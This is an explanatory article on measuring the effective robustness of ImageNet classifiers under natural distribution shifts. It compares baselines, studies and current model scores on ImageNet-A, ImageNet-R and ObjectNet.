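Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 pretrained ImageNet models in 213 settings to find out what baseline real models follow. Most of the settings were artificial alterations such as noise and blur. They fitted each baseline only to the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet-1k without any special technique for robustness. For ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, they used a matched baseline, so both axes of their plots cover the same classes. They also redrew the plots with accuracy on all 1,000 classes on the clean axis and reached the same conclusions.

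The lines fit closely, with an r² of 0.95 on ObjectNet and 1.00, after rounding, on ImageNetV2. An r² of exactly 1 would mean that clean accuracy predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy perfectly. With so little scatter, even a modest departure from the line is noticeable.

A network that falls exactly on the ObjectNet line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its accuracy drops 40 points between the two test sets. Effective robustness can therefore identify an unusual model, but it leaves out the drop that all ordinary models share, which is what Barbu and colleagues originally reported.

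Few models were far above the line on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate ones, the largest effective robustness was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes. The most accurate model in the testbed, a version of EfficientNet-L2 also trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection was slightly below the line.

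Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the images in each class. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. The measure worked as intended in this test, since a network that is only less well trained should not look more or less robust.

### The bend in ImageNet-A's trend

A single straight line does not fit the relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 all score close to chance. Above ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each extra percentage point comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

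The bend is at ResNet-50's accuracy because ImageNet-A's makers used that network to filter the images. With a stronger network, the bend would probably be at a higher accuracy. A single line fitted to all the models would pass well below the most accurate ones, which would then appear to have effective robustness just because they are more accurate than ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues instead fitted separate lines on either side of the bend.

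The gap is also hard to interpret on ImageNet-A. If an extra point of clean accuracy adds 8 points there, the gap shrinks by 7. This can look like a breakthrough in robustness even though the trend predicts it for any better classifier. On test sets without adversarial filtering, Taori and colleagues found smaller initial drops but slower progress afterwards.

ImageNet-A has been compared with Swag, a common-sense test for language models. The makers of both datasets removed examples that existing models got right. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, BERT reached 86%. In both cases, the filter left examples that were hard for the models of the time but much easier for the next ones.

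### Do training methods help on natural shifts?

Hendrycks and colleagues present their ImageNet-R results as a refutation of an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper, calling them "clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help" with natural shifts. DeepAugment, AugMix and style transfer were developed for artificial alterations, yet they improved accuracy on real paintings and toys. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested techniques on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, and every technique that had helped with artificial damage helped again.

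Taori and colleagues replied by adding ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their testbed. They confirmed the benefit on ImageNet-R, where a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. But DeepAugment provided no effective robustness on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2.

The two groups disagree less about the measurements than their papers suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that such augmentation usually gave little help on ImageNet-A, and that it did little for photographs of shopfronts in France when the network had learned from shopfronts in North America. A ResNet-50's error on the French photographs was 56.7%, compared with 55.4% after AugMix and 59.1% after DeepAugment. They concluded that augmentation helps mainly with changes in texture, which fits the difference between ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Distorting the surface of training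 photographs is reasonable preparation for the embroidery and cartoons in ImageNet-R, but it doesn't expose a network to objects in unusual positions, such as the chairs lying on their sides in ObjectNet.

The results on extra training data are also compatible. Pretraining on the full ImageNet raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-R accuracy by only 1.1 points, and Taori and colleagues likewise found that several networks trained on that collection had almost no effective robustness on ImageNet-R, or negative effective robustness. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images helped much more, cutting a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Both groups warn that Instagram contains, or may contain, many artworks, so such a network may have already trained on images like those in ImageNet-R.

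Researchers disagree about whether a new technique's success on artificial damage predicts success on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues think it is weak evidence. Across their models, robustness to artificial damage correlated only 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among augmentation methods and similar techniques, excluding adversarial training, which gives Hendrycks and colleagues some support. For ObjectNet, the correlation across all the non-standard models was 0.06. The evidence favours testing a technique on the kind of shift its developer cares about, since neither group found a technique that helped on every shift.

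Even within ImageNet-R, the best technique depends on whether we compare accuracy or effective robustness. The testbed's most accurate network without extra training data used AdvProp and scored 57.8%, with an effective robustness of 7.5 points. An adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers had the highest effective robustness among the training techniques, at 22.7 points. Unlike the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table above, it was also more accurate on ImageNet-R than its plain counterpart, by 5.7 points.

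### When models have different training data

Effective robustness is based on the assumption that ordinary ImageNet images are equally similar to every model's training data. This is reasonable for 78 networks trained on ImageNet, but less so for CLIP and its successors, which were trained on images and captions from other sources.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of clean test set can reverse a conclusion about which models are more robust. The study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shift set. The YFCC models seemed more robust when clean accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was measured on images held out from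 YFCC.

A model tends to score lower on clean images that differ from its training images. The baseline then predicts a low accuracy on the shifted images, which the model easily exceeds, so part of its apparent robustness comes from its lower clean accuracy.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues predict shifted accuracy from two clean test sets, one for each kind of training data. If *x* and *y* are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the baseline becomes a plane:

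$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

They built the second clean set by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. To fit the plane, they trained many models on parts of each collection and on mixtures of the two. They did this for YFCC and for LAION, another collection of captioned web images. The table gives the average effective robustness of CLIP models trained on a single collection. The averages also include ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

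| Training data and shift set | ImageNet as the only clean set | Two clean sets |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, ImageNet-R | +3.44 points | +1.07 points |
| YFCC, ObjectNet | +3.32 points | +1.27 points |
| YFCC, average of four shift sets | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| LAION, ImageNet-R | +9.48 points | −0.65 points |
| LAION, ObjectNet | +4.24 points | +1.77 points |
| LAION, average of four shift sets | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |

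For the comparison with LAION on ImageNet-R, r² rises from 0.216 with one clean set to 0.982 with two. Adding a second predictor cannot lower r² in a fit of this kind, but an increase that large is unlikely to be an accident. Shi and colleagues also downloaded models that they did not use in the fit, and the two-set fit predicted most of these better than the one-set fit did. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION exceeded the one-set prediction for ImageNet-R by 39.80 points and the two-set prediction by 7.49.

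Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers. Their accuracy on shifted images is roughly what one would expect given their accuracy on both kinds of ordinary image. This conclusion doesn't change how accurate they are on shifted images.

Controlling for accuracy on the second clean set may remove some of what the evaluator wanted to measure. If LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on images held out from LAION partly reflects skill with drawings, and controlling for it hides an advantage on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the usual shift sets may be more familiar to models with such broad training. Whether learning from drawings counts as robustness to drawings depends partly on the definition of robustness. The source of the skill won't matter to a company that needs to recognise cartoons, but it should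 matter to a researcher who wants to know how a model copes with unfamiliar images.

The remedy also requires knowing each model's training data, which rules out many models whose data is private. And it doesn't solve the problem of ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues left out because its filter makes it behave differently.

### One name for two measures

Papers use the term "effective robustness" for different formulas. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) uses it for the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy and notes that this differs from the usual definition. Ponnock trains small vision transformers to copy another network's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image draws on the others.

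Across 15 training runs, the ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978). When Ponnock recalculated the trend using accuracy above a fitted baseline instead of the ratio, it became negative.

For example, suppose a network's clean accuracy rises from 60% to 70% during training and its shifted accuracy rises from 24% to 30%. Its ratio of shifted to clean accuracy improves from 40% to 43%. But if ordinary networks with those clean accuracies score 24% and 33% on the shift set, its effective robustness in the original sense falls from zero to minus 3 points. Ponnock avoids this conflict in the main comparisons by comparing networks at points in training where their clean accuracies are equal or nearly equal.

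The networks also learned only 100 ImageNet classes, of which ImageNet-A contains 15 and ImageNet-R 19. If those 15 classes are of average size, the ImageNet-A score depends on about 560 images, so chance could move it by up to about four points either way. Differences between networks are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same images. However, these scores can't be compared with results on the full datasets.

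Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) also use a ratio in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*. They call a classifier robust if it scores at least 75% on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of its clean accuracy under natural shifts. Only three of the models they list meet both thresholds, and all three were trained on images with text. One of them, Google's ALIGN, has a clean accuracy of 76.4% and keeps 98.2% of it, while EfficientNet-L2 has a clean accuracy of 88.3% and keeps 80.7% of it.

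Two other models in their list show why the minimum clean accuracy matters. A small CLIP-style network trained on 12 million captioned images scores 36.0% on ImageNet and keeps 71.5% of that accuracy under shift. A large vision transformer scores 85.2% and keeps 66.2%. The small network has the better ratio, but its shifted accuracy works out to roughly 26%, compared with 56% for the transformer.

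### Averaging over several shift sets

Many papers now test on several shift sets and average the results. The choice of sets can affect how models compare, because a model's rank can differ greatly from one set to the next. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues tested 12 ResNet-50s whose developers had trained most of the network without labels. DINO came first on ImageNet, with 75.1%, but seventh on ImageNet-R. MoCo came third on ImageNet and first on ImageNet-R. OBoW came seventh on ImageNet but first on ImageNet-A, with only 3.3%.

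Ozbulak and colleagues recommend testing on all the variants and look for a single metric that combines them. That would be convenient, but it would hide that MoCo does better on drawings and OBoW does better on ImageNet-A's photographs.

A single test set can also decide which model has the higher average. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages accuracy over ImageNet and four distribution-shift test sets. Meta's PE-Core-L scores 84.10% and Google's SigLIP2-So400M scores 83.78%. PE-Core-L leads by 4.7 points on ImageNet-A, and without that set SigLIP2-So400M would be ahead by 83.3% to 82.6%.

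### What current models score

Huang and colleagues' September 2026 results cover relatively small models. *Perception Encoder* (2025), the paper that introduced PE-Core-L, also reports results for larger ones. Like CLIP, every model in the table classifies images by matching them to written class names, with no further training on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Results from | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
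|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | *Perception Encoder* | 85.4% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | *Perception Encoder* | 85.0% | 90.5% | 96.6% | 88.0% |
| PE-Core-L | *Perception Encoder* | 83.5% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| PE-Core-L | Huang and colleagues | 83.6% | 90.2% | 95.3% | not tested |
| SigLIP2-So400M | Huang and colleagues | 83.8% | 85.6% | 95.8% | not tested |
| IronViT-Softmax | Huang and colleagues | 83.3% | 82.0% | 94.1% | not tested |
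| C-RADIOv4 | Huang and colleagues | 81.1% | 80.9% | 94.6% | not tested |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, and the ObjectNet column covers the 113 that the two datasets share. *Perception Encoder* reports results for PE-Core-G with images 448 pixels square, SigLIP2-g with 384 and PE-Core-L with 336. Huang and colleagues used one evaluation protocol for all their models. Neither results table shows whether the models chose among 200 or 1,000 class names on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

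Differences of a few points between papers are weak evidence about the models. PE-Core-L's accuracy on ImageNet-A differs by 1.2 points between the two papers. C-RADIOv4 scores 80.9% here, but Tomasini and colleagues measured 87.9% with larger images.

Subtracting the scores in the table from ImageNet accuracy gives nonsensical gaps. PE-Core-G would have a gap of −7.2 points on ImageNet-A, −11.1 on ImageNet-R and −2.8 on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-R gap would imply that drawings are easier to classify than photographs. The gaps are negative mostly because the clean test uses all 1,000 classes. Neither table has a matched baseline, so the true gaps are unknown.

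Clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, so PE-Core-G's gap can be at most 7.4 points on ImageNet-A, 3.5 on ImageNet-R and 11.8 on ObjectNet. The real gaps are probably smaller, since errors in ImageNet's labels keep clean accuracy below 100%. For comparison, ResNet-50's gap was 56 points on ImageNet-R and about 88 on ImageNet-A, and the networks in the original ObjectNet study had gaps of 40 to 45 points.

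PE-Core-G may be close to the highest score the labels allow on ImageNet-A. By Volkov and colleagues' estimate, wrong labels could account for most of its 7.4% error on ImageNet-A, but only about a fifth of its 11.8% error on ObjectNet.

ObjectNet also becomes harder when the models have to choose among all 313 of its classes. PE-Core-G's accuracy then falls from 88.2% to 79.0%, and SigLIP2-g's from 88.0% to 78.1%.

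It is harder to say how much of the progress counts as effective robustness. These models learned from billions of captioned images, so a baseline fitted to ImageNet-trained networks would overstate their effective robustness, as Shi and colleagues describe. Someone could in principle build a second clean test set from PE-Core-G's training images, which are publicly available, but outside researchers cannot do the same for SigLIP2 because its images come from an internal Google collection.
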